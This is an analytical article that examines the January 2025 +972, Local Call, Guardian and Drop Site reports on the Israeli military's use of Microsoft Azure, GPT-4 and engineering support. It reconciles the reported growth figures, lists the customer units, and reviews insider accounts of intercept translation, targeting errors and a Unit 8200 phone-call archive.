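# The January 2025 reports by +972, Local Call and the Guardian on Microsoft Azure and the Israeli military

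## Background: the reports, the leaked records and the military's move to commercial clouds

On 23 January 2025, three news organisations published linked articles about Microsoft's business with the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Yuval Abraham wrote the account for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet. Harry Davies and Abraham wrote the Guardian's. The journalists reported that the IDF steeply increased its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, after 7 October 2023. It also made much more use of the AI services Microsoft sells there, including OpenAI's language model GPT-4, they reported. They added that Microsoft's specialists worked closely with military units to develop systems.

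On 7 October 2023 Hamas militants attacked Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took over 250 hostages. Israel went to war in Gaza and later in Lebanon. More than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon by February 2025, according to the local health ministries (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Associated Press, 2025). Employees of Google and Amazon had protested since 2021 against Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract. Microsoft has no part in that contract, and less was publicly known about what it sold to the military.

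### Where the records came from

Abraham explained in +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* that he worked from leaked commercial records of Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD) and from files of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The documents cover purchases, amounts of use and hours of support, but Abraham acknowledged that they do not show how the military's units used what they bought.

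At least some of the documents came through Drop Site News, an investigative outlet that ran its own story the same day. In *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers*, Grim and Ahmed (2025) wrote that Drop Site had obtained internal documents about the contracts between IMOD and Microsoft Israel and had shared them with +972, Local Call and the Guardian. Abraham wrote that the joint investigation is based "in part" on Drop Site's documents, so other records may have come from elsewhere. Neither article specifies which records came from Drop Site or identifies whoever leaked the material.

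The public knows the records through the reporters' descriptions. +972 and Drop Site quote a few words at a time and paraphrase the rest, so outside readers cannot check how the reporters arrived at a percentage or what else was on the page. Second-hand accounts have already confused one figure. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, summarised the Guardian's article as reporting at least $10 million in computing and storage services, but +972 and Drop Site both say about that sum was for engineering support.

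Abraham also interviewed sources, none of whom he named. Seven sources in IMOD, the army and the arms industry told +972 and Local Call that the army had come to depend more on civilian cloud companies for its operations in Gaza. Two sources in Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit, spoke about purchases from Azure, and three others in the unit spoke about purchases from Amazon. An intelligence officer who had served in Unit 8200 described working with Microsoft's staff before the war. +972 Magazine does not say whether these groups overlap, so the number of interviewees was between seven and thirteen.

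Later reporting supports the outline of the story. Mednick and colleagues reviewed internal company data for the Associated Press and also found a sharp wartime rise in the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology. They did not say whether their data came from the same leak, so it may not be independent evidence. Microsoft did not respond to +972's request for comment. In a May 2025 statement, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that IMOD is a customer. In June 2026, after a further review, the company committed to strengthening its human rights governance, according to Nagraj (2026).

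### What a cloud platform sells

A cloud provider owns large data centres and rents out shares of them over a network, so customers don't have to buy their own machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a standard definition written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a pool of machines shared by many customers, each of whom can add or release capacity at will and to whom the supply often appears unlimited. The basic services are storage for data and computing power to process it. Azure also sells finished services, so a customer can, for example, have a recording in Arabic transcribed or translated without first building a language model.

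Mell and Grance also include metering in the definition, because cloud customers typically pay by use. The provider has to count gigabytes stored, hours of processing or the amount of text translated. The total for a given period is the customer's consumption, and the steepest rises in the January 2025 reports are in this figure. Consumption measures only quantity, so the provider charges the same to translate an intercepted phone call as a catering contract of equal length.

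Azure is a public cloud as Mell and Grance define the term, meaning that it is housed on the provider's premises and any customer can rent space in it. A private cloud serves a single organisation, and the IDF runs one of its own.

Some military networks are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains that users have to carry data to such a system physically, for instance on a USB drive. Some cloud services can still run on these networks. Abraham described how in an August 2024 investigation for +972 and Local Call, available in full as Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*. Microsoft offers "disconnected containers", software packages for customers who need to keep their information secure, with tools including transcription, translation and image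 analysis. In 2022 Itai Binyamin, an AI expert who then worked with Azure, presented the idea to graduates of Mamram, the IDF's central computing unit. He told them that they could run Microsoft's AI on their own servers with no internet connection, and showed Microsoft's facial recognition tool picking out the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a news video.

The leaked records show that some of what the military bought from Microsoft was for air-gapped systems. +972 Magazine inferred from this that the tools were more likely to have served combat and intelligence work, not just logistics or administration. The inference is reasonable because armies keep their most sensitive work on closed networks, but these networks can also hold routine material.

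Azure customers can use GPT-4 without dealing with OpenAI, the company that developed it. Microsoft, which has reportedly invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, runs the models in its own data centres and sells access to them as a service called Azure OpenAI. Customers sign a contract with Microsoft, send text to its servers and receive answers from them. According to Microsoft's current documentation, the hosted models do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, and OpenAI cannot see what customers submit or receive.

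+972 Magazine reported that the IDF acquired GPT-4 through Azure. Mednick and colleagues also found that the military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, but their data did not identify which models. Abraham could not tell from the records whether GPT-4 ran on air-gapped or internet-connected systems. An air-gapped installation seems at least feasible, since he cited earlier reports that Microsoft had supplied the CIA with a model for analysing top-secret documents on an isolated system.

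### Why the military turned to commercial clouds

Col. Racheli Dembinsky, the commander of Mamram, gave the fullest public explanation on 10 July 2024, when she addressed about 100 people from the military and industry at the "IT for IDF" conference in Rishon Lezion, near Tel Aviv. +972 and Local Call obtained a recording and made it the starting point of the August 2024 investigation. According to the text at Responsible Statecraft, her speech was the first public confirmation that the army was using civilian companies' cloud storage and AI in the Gaza war.

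Dembinsky began with the IDF's private cloud, which runs on military servers. She called it a "weapons platform". Soldiers use it to mark bombing targets, watch live drone footage from Gaza and direct fire. When the ground invasion started in late October 2023, the army gave so many more people access that the systems overloaded. Mamram first switched on every spare server in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre. This was not enough, so the army decided to "go outside, to the civilian world", where it could buy storage and processing at the click of a button without housing the machines. A security source told +972 and Local Call that one intelligence system, the basis for many attacks in Gaza, crashed under "30 times more users". The army considered moving it to a public cloud.

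Dembinsky described AI, rather than extra capacity, as the "most important" advantage of the cloud companies, and said that working with them had made the army's operations in Gaza considerably more effective. Her slides twice showed the logos of Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, but she did not specify which services the army had bought or how they had helped. The lecture is strong evidence of the army's motives because the responsible officer gave it and it was recorded. Its only evidence about Microsoft in particular is the Azure logo, shown beside two others. The leaked records provided details of products and amounts six months later.

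Other people Abraham interviewed gave a reason that had less to do with the emergency, which was the need for storage space. The army used to make room for new information by deleting what it considered useless. Intelligence sources said that recordings were the main difficulty, because billions of audio files take up far more space than text. Col. Avi Dadon, who headed IMOD's purchasing administration until 2023, said that analysts looking for a person to "eliminate" need masses of details that seem uninteresting when first collected. He also thought the move was nearly impossible to reverse, because after uploading so much, the army would have to start deleting information again.

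Some commanders had wanted to use commercial clouds well before the war. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 at the time of the August 2024 investigation, argued that only companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft could store intelligence on the scale that Israel collects it. He proposed a secure network connecting the military's internal systems to the public cloud. The overload of October 2023 explains the timing and speed of the purchases better than it explains where the idea came from.

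Accounts differ on how much secret material left the military's own servers. The IDF told +972 and Local Call in August 2024 that it does not transfer classified information to civilian providers. But three security sources said the Military Intelligence Directorate kept one of its surveillance systems on Amazon's public cloud. Anatoly Kushnir, co-founder of Comm-IT, an Israeli firm that helps military units move to the cloud, said the most secret information and the operational systems stay on the military's servers, but some intelligence material does not.

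### How the military buys from Microsoft

Microsoft sells to the Israeli military even though it lost the competition for the government's main cloud contract. In April 2021 the Finance Ministry chose Amazon and Google for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion programme of cloud services for the public sector and the military. In *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*, published in the business daily Calcalist, Orbach (2021) reported that Microsoft, Oracle and IBM had lost, and that Microsoft and Oracle had gone to court to try to delay the announcement. The winners had to build data centres in Israel and keep the information within its borders, which Kushnir said made it easier for security bodies to use the cloud without fear of foreign courts. By contrast, many of the Microsoft data centres that served the Israeli military were in European countries, according to Grim and Ahmed.

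More than two years after Microsoft lost the tender, most civilian ministries still worked with the company, according to *Israeli ministries slow to adopt AWS, Google cloud services*, an August 2023 article in the Israeli financial newspaper Globes. The winners' data centres had opened late, and the government had not yet approved much of the software that ministries needed on the new clouds. Microsoft also already supplied products outside the public cloud, so a ministry could extend a contract with it without going through the procurement administration.

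Sources told Abraham in 2024 that Azure had for years been Israel's main cloud provider, including for military units that handle classified information. Many agencies had built their systems on it. The army could still buy outside Nimbus, through IMOD's own tenders or under older contracts. +972 Magazine reported, based on the leaked records, that Microsoft kept its ties to IMOD by running projects for unusually complex systems. Some of these involved "sensitive workloads", which none of its competitors handled.

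In August 2024 a defence source said that most new wartime contracts went through Nimbus, and Kushnir described a migration from Microsoft towards Google and Amazon that had sped up during the war. The leaked records, reported five months later, showed Azure use rising. The two investigations seem to conflict, but both can be right if the military's total demand grew fast enough for Microsoft to sell more while its share shrank. Records of purchases from Microsoft alone cannot show what that share was.

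Microsoft calls IMOD an umbrella customer, meaning that it oversees the military's overall relationship with the company. Grim and Ahmed reported that departments and units within the military still have considerable autonomy and can sign their own contracts with Microsoft, using their own budgets. They also wrote that Microsoft gave major discounts to win this business, and that Israel became one of its 500 largest customers worldwide after the war began.

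Because the purchases were spread over so many budgets, Drop Site could not determine from the documents the total value of IMOD's business with Microsoft. *Revealed* (Shehadi, 2026), a Middle East Eye article from September 2026, reported that Microsoft had signed a $125 million contract with Israel in 2024. Microsoft did not confirm which services the contract covered, so it is not yet publicly known how much of that money, if any, paid for the Azure consumption in the leaked records.

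## What the purchase records show: storage, AI services, GPT-4 and engineering hours

Reporters who saw the records mostly published the percentage or multiple by which the military's use of a service had risen since an earlier date, and seldom the amounts themselves. The size of each increase depends on the earlier date chosen, so the table below lists each figure with its baseline.

Most of the figures come from +972 Magazine, Grim and Ahmed at Drop Site, and Davies and Abraham's Guardian article, *Microsoft deepened ties with Israeli military to provide tech support* (2025). The rest come from an Associated Press investigation by Mednick and colleagues, published in February 2025. News sites carried several versions of it, one of which, *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*, also gives the value of a contract.

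| Measure | Reported figure | Baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure storage, monthly average over the war's first six months | 60% higher | Monthly average over the four months before the war | +972 Magazine; Davies and Abraham |
| Azure storage, April 2024 | Over 155% higher | June 2023 | Grim and Ahmed |
| Data on Microsoft's servers, July 2024 | Doubled, to over 13.6 petabytes | Unclear: either just before the war or March 2024 | Mednick and colleagues |
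| Use of Microsoft's servers, first two months of the war | Up by almost two-thirds | Apparently the start of the war | Mednick and colleagues |
| Azure AI services, October 2023 | 7 times as high | September 2023 | +972 Magazine |
| Azure AI services, March 2024 | 64 times as high | September 2023 | +972 Magazine; Davies and Abraham |
| GPT-4, since October 2023 | 20 times as high | Pre-war use, which began in August 2023 | +972 Magazine |
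| Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence, March 2024 | Nearly 200 times as high | About the week before 7 October 2023 | Mednick and colleagues |
| Engineering support, October 2023 to June 2024 | 19,000 hours for about $10 million | None | +972 Magazine; Davies and Abraham |
| Further support projects, 2024 | $30 million, under consideration | None | Grim and Ahmed |
| Contract between Microsoft and IMOD | $133 million | None | Associated Press |

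### Storage

The two storage percentages can both be correct because one compares averages and the other compares single months. +972 Magazine and the Guardian compare the monthly average from October 2023 to March 2024 with the monthly average from June to September 2023. Grim and Ahmed compare April 2024 with June 2023. When a quantity keeps growing, comparing its end points gives a bigger increase than comparing averages.

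The two storage figures fit together well. If storage grew at a constant rate from June 2023 and was 155% higher by April 2024, it grew about 9.8% a month. The average for the first six months of the war would then be 61% above the average for the four months before it, almost exactly what +972 and the Guardian reported. The outlets were probably describing the same data.

The calculation also shows that both figures could result from steady growth that had begun by the summer of 2023 or from a sudden jump in October, so they can't establish that the war changed the pace at which the military filled Microsoft's storage. Monthly totals could, but the articles don't include them. Col. Dembinsky's account of overloaded military servers is better evidence for an effect of the war. So is the finding by Mednick and colleagues that use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in two months,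 since growth of 9.8% a month would have raised it by only about a fifth.

Grim and Ahmed added that storage peaked just before Israel's offensive in Rafah, in southern Gaza, in May 2024. They treated storage as an important indicator of AI use, reasoning that it usually grows along with other cloud products. It is a poor indicator in this case because, over roughly the same months, the military's storage grew by a fraction of its earlier level or perhaps doubled, while its use of AI services grew many times over.

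The only absolute amount of data in these reports is the 13.6 petabytes that the military had on Microsoft's servers by July 2024. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and by Mednick and colleagues' comparison, the Library of Congress's whole book collection in digital form would fit into the total about 350 times. They wrote that the amount had doubled since "that time", which could mean March 2024 or the week before the attack, because the previous sentence mentions both.

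The pre-war date fits better with Drop Site's account. If storage had doubled between March and July 2024, it would have had to keep climbing steeply after the peak that Grim and Ahmed saw in the spring. Growth of 9.8% a month from September 2023 to April 2024 would nearly double it, a rise of 93%. On this reading, the military already had close to 7 petabytes on Microsoft's servers when the war began. This is an inference, since the two outlets' data may cover different accounts.

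### AI services and GPT-4

The increase in AI services was much steeper and came in two stages. Consumption in October 2023 was seven times that of September, even though the war began only on the seventh day of the month. By March 2024 it was 64 times the September level, having doubled on average about every seven weeks since October. About nine-tenths of the total increase came after October. This looks more like units adopting the tools one after another, or finding more work for them, throughout the winter than like the result of a single emergency purchase.

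According to +972 Magazine, translation made up about half of the average monthly consumption of AI services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The magazine also listed a speech-to-text tool and an automatic document analysis tool. Grim and Ahmed gave a similar breakdown, with translation and the Azure OpenAI service together accounting for almost 75% of use. They attributed the rest to speech and voice services and did not mention document analysis.

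In the Guardian, Davies and Abraham wrote that OpenAI's tools accounted for a quarter of the military's consumption "at one stage in 2024", whereas +972 presented a quarter as the average over a year. If a quarter was the average, the share must have been higher in some months, but if it was the level at one stage, the average could have been much lower. The Guardian also referred to OpenAI's tools in general, so its figure may include models other than GPT-4.

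The articles don't specify the unit behind these shares either. A provider can meter translation by the amount of text and transcription by the length of the audio, and these quantities can't be added together. The most natural common unit is money. If the shares are of spending, they depend on Microsoft's prices, so translation could be half of the bill without being half of the work.

All the tools on +972's list process language, in speech or in documents. Mednick and colleagues also found heavy use of transcription, translation and OpenAI's models after 7 October in their data. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported a statement from Microsoft that it had provided the military with services including Azure storage and Azure AI services, among them language translation. The statement supports the reports on the kinds of service, but not on the amounts. An intelligence agency that intercepts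 phone calls would buy this mix of tools, but so might a large bureaucracy that works in several languages.

The GPT-4 figure has the weakest baseline. According to +972 Magazine, the army began buying GPT-4 in August 2023, and its consumption since October had been 20 times greater than in the pre-war period. The pre-war figure can cover little more than two months of use. OpenAI had released the model only in March 2023, and organisations often try a new tool on a small scale before using it routinely. The increase could therefore mean that GPT-4 had become important to the military, or just that the army had moved from a small trial to ordinary use.

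Davies and Abraham wrote that consumption of Azure OpenAI products began to spike around the time of OpenAI's policy change in January 2024, about three months into the war. So the steepest growth in OpenAI's products apparently came later than the October jump in AI services as a whole. +972's wording suggests that the figure for GPT-4, 20, describes the whole period since October, while the figure for AI services, 64, describes a single month by which most of the growth had already happened. The two figures therefore don't show that GPT-4 grew more slowly than the other services.

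+972 Magazine reported that about a third of the purchases were for air-gapped systems, in a sentence about both storage and AI tools, so the figure could be read as covering everything the military bought on Azure. Davies and Abraham wrote only that "a significant proportion" of the AI services were for such systems. Their version makes more technical sense, because the military can install a translation tool on its own isolated servers, but storage space in Microsoft's public data centres is by definition on someone else's network.

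Software on an air-gapped network can't send Microsoft a running count of its use over the internet. For this third of the purchases, the records may therefore show how much the ministry ordered, which could differ from how much the units used.

### Engineering hours and contract values

The reporters published actual quantities for engineering support. Between October 2023 and the end of June 2024, IMOD bought 19,000 hours for about $10 million, or about $526 an hour. That averages about 2,100 hours a month over nine months, equivalent to some 13 full-time engineers if each works 160 hours a month.

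Thirteen is an average, and the number of people involved may have been much larger. +972 Magazine wrote that dozens of units had bought "extended engineering services", in which Microsoft's specialists work as part of the customer's team. If those units shared the 19,000 hours, each had an average of about half an engineer or less. Some may have had a specialist for a few days while others had one for months. The hours indicate the size of the service better than its importance, because a few engineers can design a system that thousands of soldiers use.

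The outlets also differ slightly on what the ministry had done by June 2024. +972 wrote that it "spent" $10 million. The Guardian wrote that it "agreed to buy" the engineering hours, and that the deals appeared to have generated about $10 million in fees. Under the Guardian's wording, Microsoft may still have had some of the hours to deliver after June. In that case, Microsoft delivered less than the work of 13 full-time engineers in those nine months, but the price per hour would be the same.

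The ministry bought 19,000 hours of support during the war, but none of the articles gives a figure for a similar period before it, so they don't establish how much more than usual this was. Some of this business predated the war. +972 Magazine reported that in recent years military intelligence had paid millions of dollars for private development meetings and workshops with Microsoft's experts.

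Grim and Ahmed reported that additional projects worth $30 million were under consideration in 2024. At $526 an hour, that would buy about 57,000 hours of support, three times the total for the first nine months of the war. These projects may not have been bought, so it would be wrong to add the $30 million to the $10 million in spending.

Ynetnews and Data Center Dynamics both misread the $10 million. Ynetnews' *Not just Google* described transactions of at least $10 million that included both technical support and increased use of Azure. The Guardian's second sentence probably caused the mistake, because it mentions computing and storage services just before the "$10m in deals" for technical support. The error makes Microsoft's business with the military look much smaller than it was. Grim and Ahmed wrote that the ministry's total contract, including its use of Azure, was much larger than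 the engineering costs.

Reporters for the Associated Press investigation saw a document with the terms of a $133 million contract between Microsoft and IMOD, worth about 13 times the engineering fees. A contract sets out what a customer commits to pay over an agreed term, but the customer may use the services unevenly during that time, so the $133 million does not measure wartime spending on AI. It is also unclear whether the contract included the engineering deals.

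### Why the Associated Press found a larger rise in AI use

The January reports put AI use in March 2024 at 64 times its pre-war level, while Mednick and colleagues at the Associated Press put it at nearly 200 times. The choice of baseline could account for the whole difference. +972 and the Guardian used all of September 2023. The Associated Press used "before the week leading up to the Oct. 7 attack", which probably means that week itself but could mean the time before it. If both investigations started from the same total for March, the Associated Press baseline must have been about a third of the September rate.

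Use could easily have been that low in a single week. When few people use a service, the total can fall sharply if one team finishes a job or goes on leave. The week before the attack also fell during Sukkot, a Jewish festival when many Israelis take time off. September had holidays too, but they took up a smaller part of the month.

The investigations may also have counted different products. The Guardian wrote about Azure's "suite of machine learning tools", and the Associated Press wrote about artificial intelligence from Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose the military used three units of AI services in September 2023, two for an established tool and one for newer tools. If use of the newer tools then grew to 190 units while use of the established tool stayed the same, total use would rise from 3 to 192 units, a 64-fold increase. A reporter who counted only the newer tools would find a 190-fold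 increase in the same records.

Prices could also explain the difference, if one set of figures measures money and the other measures the quantity of text or audio. If the average price fell by about two-thirds, the military could use 200 times as much and pay only 64 times as much. This is conceivable because Drop Site reported that Microsoft gave the military major discounts, but it did not report how large they were or whether they applied to AI services. The figures may also cover different lengths of time. The Guardian's is for a month's consumption, whereas the Associated Press wrote that use "spiked" in March, which could describe the busiest days.

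The published reports do not show which of these explanations is right, and several could apply at once. Both investigations found that AI use in March 2024 was far above its pre-war level. But combining their results into a range of 64 to 200 times would be misleading, because it would imply that both figures estimate the same quantity.

### What a multiple cannot show

A multiple does not show how much the military bought. If it spent $1,000 on AI services in September 2023, then 64 times as much is $64,000 a month, a trivial sum for an army at war. If it spent $100,000, then 64 times as much is $6.4 million a month. These amounts are invented, but the published figures are compatible with either. The 64-fold rise in AI services may therefore have involved less money than the 60% rise in storage, which started from a large base.

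The problem is worst for GPT-4, because it was a new product in 2023 and anyone who adopted it that year started from nothing, so the base was probably small. The reports also don't compare the military's use with that of other customers, and some civilian companies probably recorded increases of a similar size. Separating the effect of the war from the ordinary spread of a new technology would require data on how fast use grew among comparable organisations that were not at war. The sevenfold jump in AI services within one month is harder to explain as ordinary spread, because it coincided so closely with the start of the fighting.

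The consumption figures also don't show what the services were used for, because they measure only quantity. The air-gapped third of the purchases can be narrowed down somewhat, since those services ran on systems cut off from the internet, but the records give no similar information about the other two-thirds.

Purchase records are even weaker evidence of how the services affected the war. The number of messages a unit translated, for example, doesn't show whether analysts read them or whether any led to an air strike. Judging the effect would require records of what analysts did with the output, how often it was wrong and what their commanders then decided. Purchase records contain none of this, so evidence about use has to come mainly from the people who worked with the systems.

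## Which units were named, and what insiders say the services were used for

The January 2025 reports named eleven military units as Microsoft customers, along with a population database and an office outside the military. The journalists could describe what some of these had received but had little more than a name for others.

| Unit or system | Task | What it reportedly received | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
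| Unit 8200 | Signals intelligence | Azure, with engineers' help in using it; signed its own contract | +972 Magazine; Davies and Abraham; Grim and Ahmed |
| Unit 81 | Develops spy technology for the intelligence services | Azure and support | +972 Magazine; Davies and Abraham |
| Unit 9900 | Collects and analyses visual intelligence | Engineers' help in using cloud infrastructure | Davies and Abraham |
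| Ofek | Manages the air force's databases of potential targets | Azure | +972 Magazine |
| Ofek | As above | Communications and messaging systems | Davies and Abraham |
| Matspen | Develops operational and combat support systems | Azure | +972 Magazine |
| Sapir | Maintains the Military Intelligence Directorate's computing infrastructure | Azure | +972 Magazine |
| Mamram | Central computing for the whole military | Rapid support, requested in November 2023; signed its own contract | Davies and Abraham; Grim and Ahmed |
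| Military Advocate General's Corps | Prosecutes Palestinians, and soldiers who break the law, in the occupied territories | Azure | +972 Magazine |
| Matzov | Encryption and information security | Own contract, services not specified | Grim and Ahmed |
| Lotem | Telecommunications and information technology | Own contract, services not specified | Grim and Ahmed |
| Tikshuv | Directorate for computing, communications and cybersecurity | Own contract, services not specified | Grim and Ahmed |
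| "Rolling Stone" | System for managing the Palestinian population registry and Palestinians' movement | Maintenance on Azure | +972 Magazine; Davies and Abraham |
| Classified unit in the Prime Minister's Office | Not reported | Azure, overseen by Microsoft staff with security clearance | +972 Magazine |

The units named are only some of the customers. +972 Magazine reported that dozens of units had bought Azure services, and the Associated Press found at least 635 subscriptions in the military's agreements with Microsoft, listed under divisions, units, bases or project code words. One unit can hold many subscriptions, so the number of units that were customers can't be determined from this figure. The subscription names included "Mamram" and "8200", which supports the January reports on two of the most important entries in the table.

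The entries also overlap, because Tikshuv is a directorate that includes Mamram, according to Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies' involvement in the Israeli occupation. Mamram and Sapir run computing for other units, so units that nobody has named may have used the services they bought.

Reporters for the Associated Press also saw an urgent support request filed about two weeks after 7 October and marked as coming from "Glilot – 8200". Glilot is the base that houses Unit 8200. The request asked Microsoft to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year because downtime could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems". The sender wanted priority and so had a reason to use strong language, but the request suggests that the unit was already running something on Azure that it could not easily do without.

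### Ofek and the target bank

Ofek is the unit most relevant to any claim about air strikes because it manages the "target banks", large databases of potential targets for lethal strikes. +972 Magazine listed it as an Azure user. Davies and Abraham wrote that Ofek used Microsoft's "communications and messaging systems" during the Gaza offensive, but did not mention Azure when describing that use.

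If Ofek stored or analysed its target bank on Azure, Microsoft's platform was part of how the air force chooses what to bomb. If the unit only used Microsoft's products to exchange messages, the company's role was closer to that of an ordinary office software supplier, although officers may have discussed targets in those messages.

Abraham worked on both articles, so the difference probably does not come from conflicting sources. Ofek may have bought both kinds of product, or +972 may have used "Azure" loosely. The target bank itself may not have been on Azure. Who Profits describes it as running on the military cloud that Mamram developed and operates, and Col. Dembinsky's lecture also described soldiers marking bombing targets on the IDF's private cloud. Ofek could still have used Azure for related work, but neither January article says that Microsoft hosted the target bank.

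### Rolling Stone and the Prime Minister's Office

The accounts of the Rolling Stone registry are easier to reconcile. +972 Magazine reported that Azure was used to maintain it, Davies and Abraham referred more generally to Microsoft's technology, and Who Profits lists Azure, Office applications and Microsoft's software for managing customer records. None of them says which of the registry's data, if any, is on Microsoft's servers.

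An entry in the Rolling Stone database can determine what a Palestinian is allowed to do. The *Prologue for Living Emergency*, from an academic book on Israel's permit system, describes a man, Issa, who could not get a new magnetic card because officials still had him listed under a police restriction, even though he had brought the official form. When the author telephoned the national police headquarters, a secretary explained that only two clerks entered updates on closed cases into Rolling Stone. The system is therefore part of the everyday administration of the occupation, and evidence that Microsoft helps to maintain it does not support claims about air strikes in Gaza.

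Palestinians also have to use an app called Al Munasseq to request permits for work, medical care or family visits. In December 2026 two advocacy groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over the app, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). The groups said Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands handle the app's core functions, citing a whistleblower's technical records that Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. Microsoft replied that it takes the allegations seriously and that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor customers' workloads. The complaint concerns a different system from Rolling Stone and does not confirm what the January 2025 reports said about Rolling Stone.

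The unit in the Prime Minister's Office is the only customer in the table for which reporters described a formal role for Microsoft staff. +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft employees with security clearance have to approve and oversee the supply of cloud services there. They could do this without seeing the unit's data, but they must have known who the customer was.

### What insiders said in January 2025

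Two sources in Unit 8200 told +972 Magazine that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought storage and AI services from Azure for gathering intelligence. This is the clearest evidence in the January reports of what the services were for, and it makes the magazine's inference from the air-gapped purchases more plausible. But "gathering intelligence" could mean many kinds of work, and the magazine does not specify whether either source had used the services.

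Seven defence sources said the army was growing more dependent on commercial clouds. They were talking about civilian companies in general, so some of what they described may have involved Amazon or Google. Army sources said the rented capacity let soldiers use far more intelligence and keep it for longer.

The most detailed account came from an intelligence officer who had held a technological role in Unit 8200. Before the war he worked directly with Azure employees on a system for monitoring Palestinians. The system used so much data that the employees came to an army base to discuss whether the unit could build it on Microsoft's cloud. He called the company's developers "people who are already working with the unit", as if they were soldiers.

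This officer had first-hand knowledge, and his description fits the extended engineering services in the purchase records. But he described the development of a surveillance system before October 2023, and +972 did not quote him on whether the unit finished it or how analysts used it in the war.

### Searching intercepted calls

Mednick and colleagues reported more closely on the daily use of the tools. For their Associated Press investigation, they interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

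One intelligence officer who works with the systems said that the military uses Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, which it transcribes and translates. He relies on Azure to search the text for terms and patterns. He can, for example, find a conversation between two people within a 50-page document, or passages in which people give each other directions. Analysts can then check such passages against the military's own AI targeting systems to pinpoint a location, or check what those systems produce against the intercepts.

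According to this account, the military uses Azure to make intercepted speech searchable and its own software for targeting. Lavender, one of the in-house systems, ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. An officer who had used the systems told the Associated Press that the ranking draws on intercepted phone calls, among other intelligence. A call processed on Azure could therefore plausibly affect a person's score. But none of the officers quoted said that Azure and Lavender were directly connected, and Grim and Ahmed wrote that it was not known exactly which companies' technology Lavender used.

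An intelligence officer also told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. Arabic uses the same word for "payment" and for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube. In one instance the software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first. The officer happened to be there and caught the error, which could have put people on target lists for talking about payments.

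He gave another example, involving bad data. Several people's profiles contained only one piece of incriminating evidence, a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. It was an exam list with at least 1,000 students' names.

The officer said he had caught both errors. The article does not identify the translation software that made them, which may have been Microsoft's or another tool. The Associated Press pointed out that Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, sometimes invents text that nobody said, but it is not known whether the military used Whisper, so this is not evidence about these intercepts.

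The IDF told the Associated Press that AI tools make the intelligence process "more accurate and more effective" and produce more targets faster without a loss of accuracy. It said that analysts examine targets independently, together with high-ranking officers, and that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. An intelligence official similarly told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems.

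The IDF's rules and the officer's account can both be accurate, since the translation error got past a human checker. Whether review catches such errors depends largely on how thorough it is when there are many targets. Tal Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve one air strike. With AI systems, he said, the military now approves hundreds a week. In its statement, the IDF defended AI in general but gave no error rates. It declined to answer detailed questions about commercial AI products and did not explain what analysts did with Azure.

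### The archive of Palestinian phone calls

In August 2025 the same three outlets described one use of Azure in much more depth. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* and the Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The outlets interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

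The project dates back to a November 2021 meeting at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle between Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. According to internal Microsoft records seen by the Guardian, Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" and does not appear to have mentioned phone calls. The unit planned to move as much as 70% of its data to Azure over time, including secret and top secret material. According to one record, Nadella suggested starting with certain workloads and gradually moving towards that share. Microsoft said he attended only the last ten minutes and that nobody discussed the content of the data.

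Engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 then built a separate area within Azure with additional security, and the system began operating in 2022. Previously the unit could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, so it had to choose them in advance. With Azure it could store the calls of millions, typically for about a month. If someone later attracted attention, officers could listen to that person's stored calls.

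Some people in the unit doubted that moving the data to Microsoft was a good idea. One source told +972 Magazine that it cost significantly more than buying servers would have. Others were uneasy about keeping sensitive information abroad, and Israel's justice and finance ministries worried that foreign lawsuits could force a cloud company to hand it over.

The leaked files suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The Guardian equated this to about 200 million hours of audio, but the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Officers summed up the project's ambition as "a million calls an hour", or 720 million in 30 days. Those calls would have to average almost 17 minutes each to fill 200 million hours, so the unit probably either kept many calls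 for much longer than a month, or the servers held a lot of other material.

Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped officers prepare lethal air strikes in Gaza. One source told the Guardian that before a strike on someone in a densely populated area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. The article does not explain what the officers were listening for, but they may have wanted to confirm where the target was or find out who else was there.

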